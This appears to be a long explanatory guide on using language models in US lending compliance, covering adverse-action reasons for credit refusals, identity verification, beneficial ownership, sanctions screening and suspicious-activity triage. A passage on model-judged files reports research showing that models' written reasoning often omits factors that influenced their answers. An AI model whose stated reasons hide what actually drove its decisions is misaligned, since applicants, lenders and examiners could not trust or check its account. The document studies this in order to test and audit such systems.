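Copying such a list is easy for a language model. Geng, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), using 500 loans that the online lender LendingClub issued between 2007 and 2011. They trained two scoring models, a logistic regression and a more complex model built from decision trees, and ranked the factors behind each prediction. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to return the rankings as ordered lists. Only one of the 3,000 outputs contained an error. It changed a late-payment count for the "past 2 years" to one for the "past 2 months", which would have given the applicant a false reason in a real notice.

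The results were much worse when the language models had to work out the main factors themselves. They received the applicant's details and the predicted risk, but not the ranking, and had to name the four most important of 24 factors. On average, between 6% and 23% of the factors they named were in the true top four, compared with about 17% for choosing at random. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the models' averages to between 18% and 52%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models relied on general ideas about credit, which may or may not match what drove a particular prediction. A lender that gives a language model the file and the outcome and asks for the reasons will therefore mostly get plausible guesses.

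Explaining the reasons in prose is riskier than listing them, even when the prompt includes the attributions. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a scoring system from five models, trained and tested it on 32,581 consumer loan applications, and had a small language model explain the results. The prompt included the four strongest factors and whether each had raised or lowered the risk. They then audited the explanation for one applicant, a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system estimated the risk of default at 94%.

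The language model's explanation listed the applicant's age, income, housing status and loan purpose as factors that raised her risk. According to the attributions, her age, income and loan purpose had each slightly lowered it. The size of the loan, which the explanation omitted, had raised it almost three times as much as any other factor. An adverse-action notice using this explanation would have left out the principal reason and indicated that the lender had counted her age against her, which ECOA allows only in narrow circumstances.

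Pratama and Tseng think the model's general beliefs about credit overrode the numbers in its prompt. Their model had 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and one case can't show how often such errors happen. A large 2026 model would probably make fewer of them. But this error occurred despite the usual precautions, including an instruction to refer to named factors and a setting that removed randomness. Without randomness, the model would make the same mistake every time it received the same prompt.

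They recommend three automatic checks on every draft:

- Every factor it names was in the list the model received.
- Each factor pushed the risk in the direction the text claims.
- The strongest factor appears.

If a draft fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. The lender could go further and take the reasons from a lookup table that matches each factor with wording the compliance team has approved, so that the model writes only the rest of the letter.

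These checks compare the text only with the attributions, which can be misleading. In the same system, a past default on the applicant's credit record ranked 16th of 17 inputs, because the scoring model relied on an internal loan grade that already reflected past defaults. A notice based on the attributions would leave out the default. Giving "loan grade" as the reason would probably also be too vague, since it is close to telling the applicant that she failed the lender's internal standards. The lender has to trace the grade back to the facts that produced it.

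### Checking one notice by rerunning the decision

The lender with the 19% applicant asks a language model for a notice, and the draft gives four reasons:

> Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report; card balances high in relation to limits; excessive obligations in relation to income; length of employment.

The draft reads well, and "length of employment" is on the CFPB's checklist. An automatic comparison with the table should flag the draft, but the lender can also test it directly against the scoring model by changing one factor at a time to the reference value, leaving the rest of the file alone and rerunning the decision.

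| Factor changed | New predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Inquiries, from 5 to 1 | 15% |
| Card balances, from 92% to 45% of limits | 13% |
| Credit history, from 14 months to 6 years | 13% |
| Debt payments, from 38% to 33% of income | 17% |
| Time in job, from 4 years to 3 | 20% |

Changing the time in her job makes the prediction worse, so it had helped her and can't be a reason for the refusal. The test also exposes an omission, since the length of her credit history matters as much as her card balances. The corrected notice, with the sections the law requires but without the addresses and standard paragraphs, might read:

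> We cannot approve your request for a personal loan. The principal reasons are:
>
> - number of recent inquiries on your credit report
> - card balances high in relation to your credit limits
> - length of credit history
> - debt payments high in relation to your income
>
> We based this decision partly on a report from the credit bureau named below. The bureau played no part in the decision and can't tell you why we made it. You can get a free copy of the report if you ask within 60 days, and you can dispute anything in it that is wrong.

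The checklist has no entry for card balances, so the lender had to add one. The lender also replaced the checklist's "limited credit experience" with the factor the model scored. If the lender used a credit score, the notice would also have to include the score, its range, its date and its key factors.

Rerunning the model with one factor changed can also make a factor that counted look irrelevant. Suppose a model adds a single penalty for a recent bankruptcy or foreclosure, and an applicant has both. Changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. If changing a factor makes no difference, the lender should therefore test it in combination with related factors before deleting it from the notice. The lender should also avoid testing impossible files, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history, because the model's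 output for them may mean little.

### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Faithfulness is the match between a stated reason and what drove the output. Researchers measure it in many ways, and two accepted measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show this for three measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the model's score falls when the tester removes the named factors. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the score remains when the tester keeps only the named factors. *Infidelity* applies to numerical attributions and measures how badly they predict the change in the score when the inputs change.

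The same applicant shows how the first two can conflict. Suppose the lender wants to give only two reasons and is choosing between "inquiries and card balances" and "card balances and credit history". The tester removes a factor by setting it to the reference value.

| Two reasons in the notice | Risk with those factors removed | Risk with only those factors kept |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries and card balances | 9% | 12% |
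| Card balances and credit history | 13% | 14% |

Removing the inquiries and card balances lowers the risk from 19% to 9%, below the cut-off, so that pair scores higher on comprehensiveness. But keeping only the card balances and credit history gives a risk of 14%, closer to the original 19%, so this second pair scores higher on sufficiency. Both tests use the same model and applicant, and both calculations are correct.

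Shanklin and colleagues reconstructed eight such measures in a common mathematical form. Each compares the model's score on the real file with its scores on altered files. The measures differ in which alterations they use, which response they count as favourable and how they combine the results. They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because a list of reasons can be read in several ways. Listing "card balances" might mean that the refusal depended on them, that they were enough to cause it, or that they contributed more than most other factors. The right measure depends on what the notice is for.

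They applied this to a procedure for choosing reasons that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo had proposed. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant could understand, calculates Shapley values against an approved reference applicant, and names the factors with the largest values.

The choice of reference affects which reasons appear in the notice. The Wells Fargo researchers considered several references, but their illustration used someone at a favourable level on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off, because the notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval, and because the first method in the CFPB's commentary uses people who only just passed. In the worked refusal, the applicant's four years in her job would have counted against her if the reference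 had been someone with ten, and "length of employment" might then have been a correct reason.

They found it harder to decide how the procedure should treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the model's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments alone add 3, and inquiries alone add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either the history or the card use would help the applicant more. If the card-use figure in her credit report were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

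That is a strong objection if the notice exists to help people correct errors and improve their finances. The notice is also meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders disclose the basis of their decisions. The 2022 circular traced both purposes to a 1983 appeals court ruling and a Senate report. Dividing responsibility among all the contributing factors may discourage discrimination better than picking out the ones an applicant could change. Shanklin and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter, and say that a lender using the procedure should justify its choice.

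For many applicants, the lender can avoid the conflict by giving more reasons. In the worked refusal, only four factors raised the risk, and the corrected notice names them all. Giving more reasons helps less when a decision depends on many small factors. In Pratama and Tseng's system, the top four factors made up about 72% of an applicant's total attribution on average. The system combines two attribution methods, which also ranked the factors differently. Owning a home came first in one ranking and 11th in the other.

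### When the language model judges the file

A lender can also give the whole file to a language model and ask it for a decision and the reasons. This is simpler to build, but the reasons are much harder to defend because the lender has no fixed list of factors to divide the result among and no scorecard to check the text against. Whether the model writes out its reasoning before the decision or gives its reasons afterward, the text may leave out factors that affected the decision.

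In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a note suggesting that a particular answer was correct. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail isn't a sign that an explanation is honest.

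The tests used exam questions rather than loan files, and both models are old by December 2026. Newer models' stated reasons may include more of what influences them. But a surname or a mention of a church could affect a credit rating in the same way that a hint can affect an exam answer, and the lender wouldn't learn this from the stated reasons. In Bowen and colleagues' mortgage audit, GPT-4 Turbo's description of itself didn't match its recommendations, which suggests the same problem.

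People also give reasons that aren't the real ones, but that supports testing a language model's reasons more than it supports accepting them. A loan officer may sincerely cite an applicant's debts when a bad first impression decided the matter, and regulators have accepted loan officers' reasons for 50 years. A model's reasons are easier to test, because the lender can rerun the same file with one detail changed, whereas a loan officer would remember the first version. But a loan officer can answer questions about a file under oath, and nobody can when a model decides alone.

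To test a stated reason, the lender has to rerun the file many times, because the model's answers vary. Suppose the personal lender's model refuses an applicant and gives "irregular employment" as the reason. These results are invented too:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 45 |
| Gap in employment filled | 43 |
| Letter rewritten in plain standard English, same facts | 12 |

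Filling the employment gap makes almost no difference, so the main reason was how the letter was written, not employment. The lender can't fix this by changing the reason on the notice to "writing style", because writing style might be a proxy for national origin. The lender should withdraw the decision and assess the applicant again without the letter.

This test worked because somebody thought to rewrite the letter. A file with bank statements, payslips and two letters contains thousands of details that might have mattered, alone or together, and the tester can try only some of them. Asking the model which to try is a reasonable start, but the lender most needs to find the influences the model leaves out. Rewriting can also change more than one detail at a time. With a scoring model that has 24 inputs, the tester can change every input separately, though combinations are still difficult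 to test.

A lender that wants to use free text can avoid most of the problem by using the language model only to extract facts, such as the length of an employment gap or the number of missed payments, and leaving the decision to a scorecard or a fixed rule. The lender can then check each fact against the document it came from and calculate the reasons in the usual way. This method excludes any information the lender didn't define in advance, which is much of what makes free text attractive. The problem also returns if the model extracts a judgement, such as a stability rating from one to five, because the lender can't explain the rating.

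### What the law leaves open

Neither Regulation B nor its commentary specifies a measure of faithfulness. The commentary's two methods provide a benchmark for scorecards, but it is unclear what the commentary means by the factors "actually considered" when the lender uses a language model. A lender could argue that the model considered everything in its prompt, so any factor in the file would be an accurate reason. That reading would make the duty almost meaningless, because the lender could pick whichever factor looked best. The word "principal" in the regulation suggests a stricter test, under which a reason must have made a real difference to the outcome. But it doesn't settle whether the lender should test this by changing factors one at a time, keeping only the named ones, or dividing the result among the factors.

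The law also does not set an acceptable error rate. Automatic checks on each draft would help a lender rely on Regulation B's allowance for inadvertent errors. A lender that knew its model often gave the wrong reasons would struggle to show that later errors were inadvertent. Until a court or the CFPB chooses a measure, the most defensible course is to pick one before launch, record why it suits the purpose of the notice, and apply it to every refusal. Choosing a measure case by case would let the lender keep whichever reasons it preferred.

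It is also unclear when a reason found in free text is specific enough. "Information in your letter" almost certainly isn't, for the same reason the CFPB rejected "purchasing history". A conclusion drawn from the letter might be specific enough, since the checklist includes "temporary or irregular employment", which summarises facts without listing them, and the lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant. If the model relied on a letter describing three short jobs in a year, "temporary or irregular employment" is probably sufficient.

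Reasons are hardest to state when the model responded to something no checklist anticipates, such as an unconvincing explanation for a missed payment. "Explanation of missed payment not accepted" identifies the issue, but doesn't tell the applicant whether she needed a hospital record, a different account of events or better writing. The withdrawn 2023 circular would have supported giving more detail, while the commentary's "length of residence" example suggests that a short label can be enough. If repeated tests can't link the refusal to anything in the file that the lender can name, the lender has no specific reason to put in the notice, and ECOA makes no exception for that.

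## Verifying identity and screening names with a language model

Before the bank lends to the mortgage applicant, it has to establish who she is and check that it may deal with her. The identity rules prescribe results and mostly let the bank choose the method, so a language model can do much of the checking. Sanctions law prescribes no method, but the bank violates it by dealing with a banned party, even if it checked carefully.

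### What a bank must collect and verify

Every bank needs a written customer identification programme as part of its wider anti-money-laundering programme. FinCEN proposed revising the rules for the wider programme in April 2026. The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (official online text as of July 2026) requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, which includes a loan. A US person must give a taxpayer number. Anyone else can give either a taxpayer number or the number of a passport or similar government document.

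A model can collect these details in a chat or copy them from documents the applicant uploads. It shouldn't look up a missing name, date of birth or address, because the customer has to provide those. Banks can get the taxpayer number from a third party for any account, under an order that the OCC, the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration issued in June 2025 with FinCEN's agreement. The Federal Reserve joined them soon afterwards. For credit cards, the bank may get all four details from a third party before extending credit.

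The bank must then verify her identity within "a reasonable time" after opening the account, a period the rule doesn't define. Its procedures must allow it to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who she is. It can rely on documents, such as an unexpired driving licence or passport with a photograph. It can also use non-documentary methods, such as contacting her, checking her details against a credit bureau or public database, or checking references with another bank. Most banks that open accounts online will need both, because the procedures must address customers who never appear in person.

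The rule does not require a human to make these comparisons, but the bank cannot transfer responsibility to a software supplier and must answer for any mistakes the supplier's model makes. The bank may rely on another firm's checks only if that firm is a financial institution under a federal regulator, has its own anti-money-laundering programme and certifies its compliance every year.

The record-keeping duty is easy to break with a language model. The bank must record a description of the documents and methods it used, the results, and how it resolved any substantive discrepancy, and keep that record for five years after making it. Suppose the applicant's licence gives her name as Katarzyna Nowak-Reed, her application says Kasia Reed, and her payslip has a third version and an old address. An employee would notice the differences and write down why they were innocent. A model told to produce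 one clean customer record may choose one version and leave no record of the discrepancy or its explanation. It is safer to have the model list every value it finds, with its source document, and to resolve the differences in a separate step.

### Reading identity documents

Ordinary software can check some of what a model reads. The coded lines at the bottom of a passport's photo page include check digits. To calculate one, the software multiplies the digits of, say, a date of birth by 7, 3 and 1 in rotation, adds the results and keeps the last digit of the total. For someone born on 17 March 1985, the code 850317 gives 56 + 15 + 0 + 21 + 3 + 7 = 102, so the check digit is 2. If the model misreads the 3 as an 8, the total becomes 137, and the software detects the mistake because the result is 7 instead of the printed 2. A matching digit shows that the model probably read the line correctly,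 but not that the passport is genuine.

It is also unclear how to classify an uploaded photograph of a licence. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explain that a bank may accept a photocopy of an absent company owner's licence, but that the identification rule for customers doesn't permit this. The FAQs don't address a photograph that a customer takes on her own phone during an application. A cautious bank would treat the photograph as one piece of evidence and also confirm her details by a non-documentary method.

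Generative AI has made that second check more important. In November 2024 FinCEN issued an alert on deepfakes, meaning synthetic images, audio or video that look or sound real. Banks had been filing more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving false or altered identity documents. Its warning signs included a photograph that doesn't fit the customer's stated age and identity documents that contradict one another. A language model can help make such comparisons across a file. To decide whether an image is synthetic or a document is forged, however, the bank needs tools built for that purpose and, where possible, confirmation from the issuer or another independent source. A language model's output that a licence "appears authentic" is weak evidence unless the bank has tested the model on known forgeries.

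The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, accepted in its 2020 guidance on digital identity that remote identification can carry a standard or even lower risk if it uses a reliable, independent digital ID system with suitable safeguards. A model reading a photograph is not such a system.

The list of acceptable documents may also change. The White House's May 2026 executive order, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*, gave the Treasury and financial regulators 180 days to consider stricter identification rules that account for the risks of foreign consular identity cards. A bank would do better to keep its list of accepted documents in a table than in a prompt, so that it can update the list without changing how the model behaves.

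### Tracing who owns a company

When a company opens an account, the bank must also identify the company's beneficial owners. The eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* defines these as everyone who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. The rule covers banks, credit unions, securities brokers and a few other kinds of firm. It exempts some accounts, including certain loans to buy equipment.

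The FAQs include an example of the arithmetic. Companies A and B each own half of the customer. Allan owns 60% of A and Betty owns 40%. Betty, Carl and Diane each own a third of B.

| Person | Through A | Through B | Total | Beneficial owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan | 30% | – | 30% | Yes |
| Betty | 20% | 16⅔% | 36⅔% | Yes |
| Carl | – | 16⅔% | 16⅔% | No |
| Diane | – | 16⅔% | 16⅔% | No |

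A language model is well suited to extracting these holdings from shareholder registers, partnership agreements and foreign filings, and ordinary code can then do the multiplication. The extraction has to be complete, because if the model misses Betty's shares in B, her calculated total falls to 20% and she drops off the list.

Instead of doing this tracing, however, the bank may accept the customer's own statement of who its owners are, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the statement. It still has to verify Allan's and Betty's identities, but not their ownership stakes.

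Sanctions law can apply to owners whom the ownership rule leaves out. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is off limits if sanctioned parties together own half or more of it, even if the company is on no list. Suppose OFAC has sanctioned Carl and Diane. Together they own two-thirds of B, which owns half of the customer, so both B and the customer are off limits. The bank could comply fully with the ownership rule by screening Allan and Betty, and never learn Carl's or Diane's name. This is a good reason to have a model read riskier customers' filings even when the ownership rule doesn't require it.

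If a bank uses a language model to search more widely than the rule requires, and the model finds a filing that contradicts the customer's statement, the bank can no longer safely rely on that statement. It isn't clear whether the bank legally "knows" a fact that is in a model's output but that no employee has read. The bank should therefore make sure that contradictions reach someone who can act on them.

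In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. Banks must now identify the owners when the company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. A model that monitors news and filings could turn up facts that cast doubt on earlier information, and the bank would then have to identify the owners again.

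In August FinCEN permanently ended the duty of US companies to report their owners to a federal database and announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they need to name only their non-US owners (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). Banks had hoped to use the database for their own checks (Sanneh, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, 2026). A model can't trace owners who aren't named in any filing, so for many US companies the customer's statement will remain the main source of ownership information.

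On 17 November FinCEN proposed to write the February relief into the rule and make two changes that concern immigration. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), banks would no longer be able to accept a company owner's individual taxpayer identification number, which many people without a Social Security number use. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors warrant it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The proposal covers only company owners, so it wouldn't change what the mortgage applicant has to provide.

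Regulators weren't requiring banks to verify citizenship as of June, but smaller banks in particular were unsure what to expect, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory*. WilmerHale advises banks to be judicious about asking, since Congress, states or a later administration may examine their reasons. A bank that lets a model decide whom to ask may also be discriminating by national origin under ECOA if the model treats a foreign-sounding name as the risk factor and the customer wants credit. A written list of risk factors that doesn't include names or accents would be easier to defend.

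### Matching names against sanctions lists

The duties described so far require reasonable procedures, but sanctions liability is strict. A bank can therefore face a civil penalty even if its software missed the match, as Venkataraman points out in *OFAC Sanctions Screening with AI Agents*, a software vendor's guide. OFAC takes a firm's compliance programme into account when it decides how to respond to a violation, so good procedures affect the size of the penalty, but they don't change whether there was a violation.

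Most screening software uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings of letters are. One common method counts the letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other. By that count, "Havin Bank Ltd" is four letters away from "Havin Bank Limited", although they are plainly the same firm. An unrelated "Haven Bank Limited" is only one letter away from "Havin Bank Limited".

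Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested whether language models improve screening. They work at the Federal Reserve Board but wrote in a personal capacity. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four entries: an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a variant that meant the same thing, and a similar one that didn't. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help write the variants. Eight other models, four large and four small, then scored every pair from 0 to 100.

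The researchers compared the language models with the best fuzzy method, which combined several measures after abbreviations such as "Ltd" had been standardised. On average, across cut-offs from 80 to 95, the large models produced 92% fewer false matches and found 11% more of the true ones. The small models found just as many true matches and produced 80% fewer false ones. The models' lead in finding true matches was 40% over basic fuzzy methods on the raw text but about 17% once the text was standardised, so much of that lead came from things simpler software can learn. Standardising the text hardly affected the reduction in false matches.

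These results are encouraging for company names in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, but they don't cover the mortgage applicant. Allen and Hatfield excluded people's names because OFAC's lists contain so many phonetic transliterations, which the study didn't try to assess. Also, all ten countries in the test use the Roman alphabet, while the most common languages of origin on the lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

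Matching is hardest for names from those languages. The Chinese surname 張 is usually spelled Zhang for people from Beijing, Chang for people from Taipei and Cheung for people from Hong Kong, so a letter-by-letter comparison can miss a true match. A model that links all three spellings will find more true matches, but it will also match many unrelated people, since millions share the surname. Errors may therefore be more common for some groups than others, which matters when a check leads to a refusal.

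When a name is common, spelling alone can't show whether a customer is the person on a list, so the reviewer needs other facts. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a shift from comparing names to comparing stories. A language model can compare a customer's employer, home town and business partners with a listed person's biography, much as friends work out which Stephen they mean by recalling his school or whom he used to date. OpenSanctions sells the kind of data this method needs, so it has an interest in the trend, but the reasoning is sound. The method is limited by the quality of the biographies, and a list entry with only a name and a year of birth gives the model little to compare.

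Language models are slow, which limits where a bank can use them. In Allen and Hatfield's test, the large models took about half a second per pair, while the fuzzy methods processed all 400 pairs in about seven milliseconds. The researchers also tried a cascade, in which software accepts exact matches, rejects pairs with a fuzzy score below 45 and accepts those above 98. Only the remaining pairs go to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy. They suggest using cascades for payments, which have to clear in near real time, and using models more freely for new accounts and loans.

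The researchers chose the lower limit of 45 by looking at the same pairs they then tested. A true match written in an unfamiliar transliteration could score below that limit, and the cascade would discard it before it reached the language model. A bank should therefore set its own limit using its own customers' names.

### Judging adverse news

Banks often search for news linking a customer to crime or corruption. FinCEN's FAQs state that the due diligence rule doesn't categorically require these searches for customers or company owners, though many banks treat them as compulsory. A bank must understand each customer relationship well enough to build a risk profile, and it may decide that a low-risk customer needs no search.

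Keyword searches for news return many irrelevant articles. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an agent that searches the web for a person, retrieves relevant documents and calculates an "Adverse Media Index". They tested it with several language models on sanctioned people, people on regulators' watchlists, politically exposed persons (holders of prominent public positions) and clean names from academic sources. They report that it can distinguish high-risk people from low-risk ones.

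That comparison is probably easier than a bank's daily work. Sanctioned people tend to have extensive coverage of their sanctions, and academics tend to have web pages that identify them. A bank's typical hard case is a private person with no coverage who shares a name with someone convicted of fraud. To test an agent on such cases, the bank would need to pair ordinary customers with notorious namesakes and count how often the agent attributes the crime to the wrong person.

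The agent also has to distinguish accusations from convictions and notice when a court later cleared someone. A reviewer can't see any of this from a single index number. It would be more useful for the agent to return each article with the passage it relied on, the facts that link the article to the customer and the facts that don't fit. A reviewer can check those in a minute or two. If the bank refuses a loan partly because of the search, it may also have to give the applicant a disclosure about outside information.

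### One million names and 20 true matches

Half the pairs in Allen and Hatfield's test were true matches, but hardly any are in a bank's customer base, so the same error rates would produce a larger share of false alerts. Suppose a bank screens one million names, 20 of which belong to sanctioned parties. If its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it raises 19 true alerts and about 20,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in a thousand is real.

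The bank adds a language model to review the alerts. The model clears 90% of the false alerts but also 2% of the true ones.

| | Filter alone | Filter and model |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts left for staff | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| True alerts left for staff, on average | 19 | 18.62 |
| Sanctioned parties missed, on average | 1 | 1.38 |

The model saves 18,000 reviews, or 3,000 hours of work if each takes ten minutes. It also misses an average of 0.38 more sanctioned parties, and there is about a 32% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁹) that it clears at least one of the 19 true alerts.

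The bank has to base its decision on the second figure. The value of saving 3,000 hours is limited and the bank can calculate it, but a missed party can send payment after payment, each a possible violation. Under strict liability, the reviews saved do not reduce what the bank is liable for. The saving is also visible in the first week, while a wrongly cleared match may not come to light for years, if ever, so a bank that judges the model by its visible results will almost certainly think it is doing well.

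People make mistakes too. Someone who reviews alerts all day and finds one real match in a thousand will start clearing them by habit. If staff would have missed 5% of the true alerts, a model that misses 2% is an improvement. This is a good argument for using the model only if the bank has measured its staff's error rate, for instance by slipping known matches into their queue, rather than assumed it.

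A cautious deployer starts by deciding what share of true matches the model may clear, and then accepts whatever saving that allows. Suppose the model scores each alert from 0 to 100 and clears everything below a cut-off. These results are invented:

| Cut-off | Reviews saved | True alerts cleared | Extra parties missed, on average | Reviews saved per extra party missed, compared with the row above |
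|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,000 | 0.1% | 0.019 | about 630,000 |
| 20 | 16,000 | 0.5% | 0.095 | about 53,000 |
| 50 | 18,000 | 2% | 0.38 | about 7,000 |

The bank gets most of the benefit from clearing the obvious cases, which it can do at very little risk. Eliminating the last 2,000 reviews is by far the riskiest part.

A real model may not offer this choice. The models in the Federal Reserve study gave nearly all pairs a score close to 0 or close to 100, so changing the cut-off changed their results little. Allen and Hatfield treat this as an advantage, since a bank could set a high cut-off without missing more matches. But when such a model is wrong, its score is still likely to be close to 0 or 100, so a stricter cut-off won't catch the mistake. The bank can then add a condition outside the model. For example, it might let the model clear an alert only when two facts in reliable documents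 contradict the list entry, such as a birth date that differs by 30 years and a different nationality, and send all other alerts to staff.

Proving that a model wrongly clears few true matches takes more data than most banks have. If it makes no mistakes on 19 true matches, its real error rate could still be as high as about 15%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, the bank needs 149 true matches without a mistake, and for 0.1% it needs almost 3,000. Few banks see that many in decades, so most will have to create test cases by varying real list entries. These invented variants may be easier than the ones real people use, which was also a weakness of the Federal Reserve study. Reviewing a random sample of cleared alerts is of limited help because nearly all of them are harmless. If the bank rechecked 1,000 of the 18,000, it would have about a one-in-18 chance of finding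 any particular missed match.

The bank could also use the saved time to search more widely. This may be the model's greatest benefit, and a bank that uses the model only to cut staff gives it up. Suppose the bank loosens the filter so that it catches 99% of the sanctioned parties but wrongly flags 4% of other customers. Without the model, staff would face 40,000 false alerts. With it, they would face about 4,000, a fifth as many as with the original filter alone, and the average number of missed parties would fall from 1 to about 0.6. These figures are invented, and a looser filter might produce harder alerts on which the model does worse.

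### Does a model's clearance count as a review?

If the mortgage applicant's name resembles one on OFAC's list, the model might clear the alert without any employee looking at it. Neither the identification rule nor the ownership rule states whether that review is adequate, and the answer depends partly on which duty is at issue.

Under sanctions rules, a bank's liability depends on whether it cleared the name correctly, regardless of how adequate the review was or whether a person or a model carried it out. The adequacy of the review matters afterwards, when OFAC weighs the bank's compliance programme. A bank that had tested the model on difficult names and limited what it could clear would have a much better case than one that had switched it on to reduce a backlog.

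The identification rule is different because it applies to the bank's procedures. Those procedures must allow the bank to determine whether a customer is on certain government lists of terrorists and to form a reasonable belief about the customer's identity. The rule doesn't explicitly require a person to make the determination, and FinCEN's FAQs let banks choose how they rate customers' risk. A bank can therefore argue that a tested model is just another method. An examiner could reply that the bank must be able to state the grounds for its belief, and that the model's explanation of its answer may not give the actual reason for it, as with credit refusals.

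A bank's decision to clear an alert is most defensible when it rests on facts that anyone can check. "Cleared: date of birth on passport is 1985, listed person born 1951" is a sound explanation whether an employee or a model wrote it, provided the passport says 1985. "Cleared: low likelihood of match" contains no facts for an examiner to check. Until FinCEN or OFAC addresses the point, a bank can reasonably let a model close alerts on checkable facts, but should have a person decide those that depend on a judgment of likelihood.

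## Triaging alerts and drafting suspicious activity reports

Once an account is open, the bank has to monitor the money passing through it. Suppose nine people who have never paid a customer before send him $900 each over four days, and he forwards $7,900 of the $8,100 to a crypto exchange within hours. The senders could be friends sharing the cost of something, or fraud victims whose money he is passing on for a criminal. Software can spot the pattern, but someone has to find out which explanation is right. A language model can do part of that work.

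### From transaction to report

Transaction monitoring starts with rules or scoring models that produce alerts. A typical rule flags any customer who sends more than a set number of payments to new payees within a set period. A scoring model combines many signals, such as the age of the account and the ratio of money in to money out, and flags customers whose score is above a cut-off. A first reviewer closes the alerts that have an innocent explanation and escalates the rest to an investigator, who gathers the account history, identity records and any earlier cases. The bank then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

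US firms filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2024, or nearly 13,000 a day, according to *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026). FinCEN estimates that the final stages of preparing a SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, *Co-Investigator AI*, 2025). Even at 25 minutes each, those stages would take almost two million hours for 4.7 million reports, not counting time spent on alerts that banks closed without filing.

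### When a bank must file

A bank must report transactions that total at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that the transactions make no sense for the customer and have no reasonable explanation. The nine payments are over that threshold. For other suspected crimes, the bank regulators' rules set a threshold of $25,000 if the bank can't identify a suspect, and no minimum if it suspects one of its own staff. The threshold for money transmitters is generally $2,000.

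The bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. In urgent cases, such as suspected terrorist financing, it must also notify law enforcement immediately. An alert alone doesn't start the filing period, because the bank may take a reasonable time to review it. When the period starts is less clear if a language model does the reviewing. If the model flags payments as apparent fraud on Monday and nobody reads its note for three weeks, an examiner could argue that the bank had reason to suspect fraud from that Monday. A cautious bank would record when the model produced each note and set a short deadline for a person to read it.

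The report identifies the subject, the dates and type of activity, and the filing firm. A narrative explains who did what, when, where and how, and why the bank finds it suspicious. The bank must keep a copy and the supporting documents for five years, and must not reveal the report to the customer. Since March 2025, OFAC has required firms to keep sanctions records for ten years, according to the consultancy BDO (2026).

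FinCEN and the bank regulators said in an October 2025 FAQ that banks have no duty to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. If a bank does document one, a short statement will usually be enough, though a complex case may need more. The guidance saves little work when a language model closes the alert, because the model can write the statement in seconds. Without these statements, the bank would also find it much harder to check which alerts the model had closed wrongly and why.

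### Closing alerts

As in sanctions screening, wrongly closed alerts are the hardest errors to notice, so the number of alerts a model closes is a poor measure of how well it works.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared six methods of triage. Its main dataset contained 20,000 synthetic alerts modelled on a real bank's confidential records. The table restates the results as outcomes per 100 suspicious alerts.

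| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated, out of 100 | Innocent alerts escalated with them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 78 | 355 |
| Statistical model using account features | 66 | 91 |
| Statistical model using the transaction network | 71 | 83 |
| Language model given only the alert and transactions | 60 | 134 |
| Language model given retrieved evidence | 73 | 76 |
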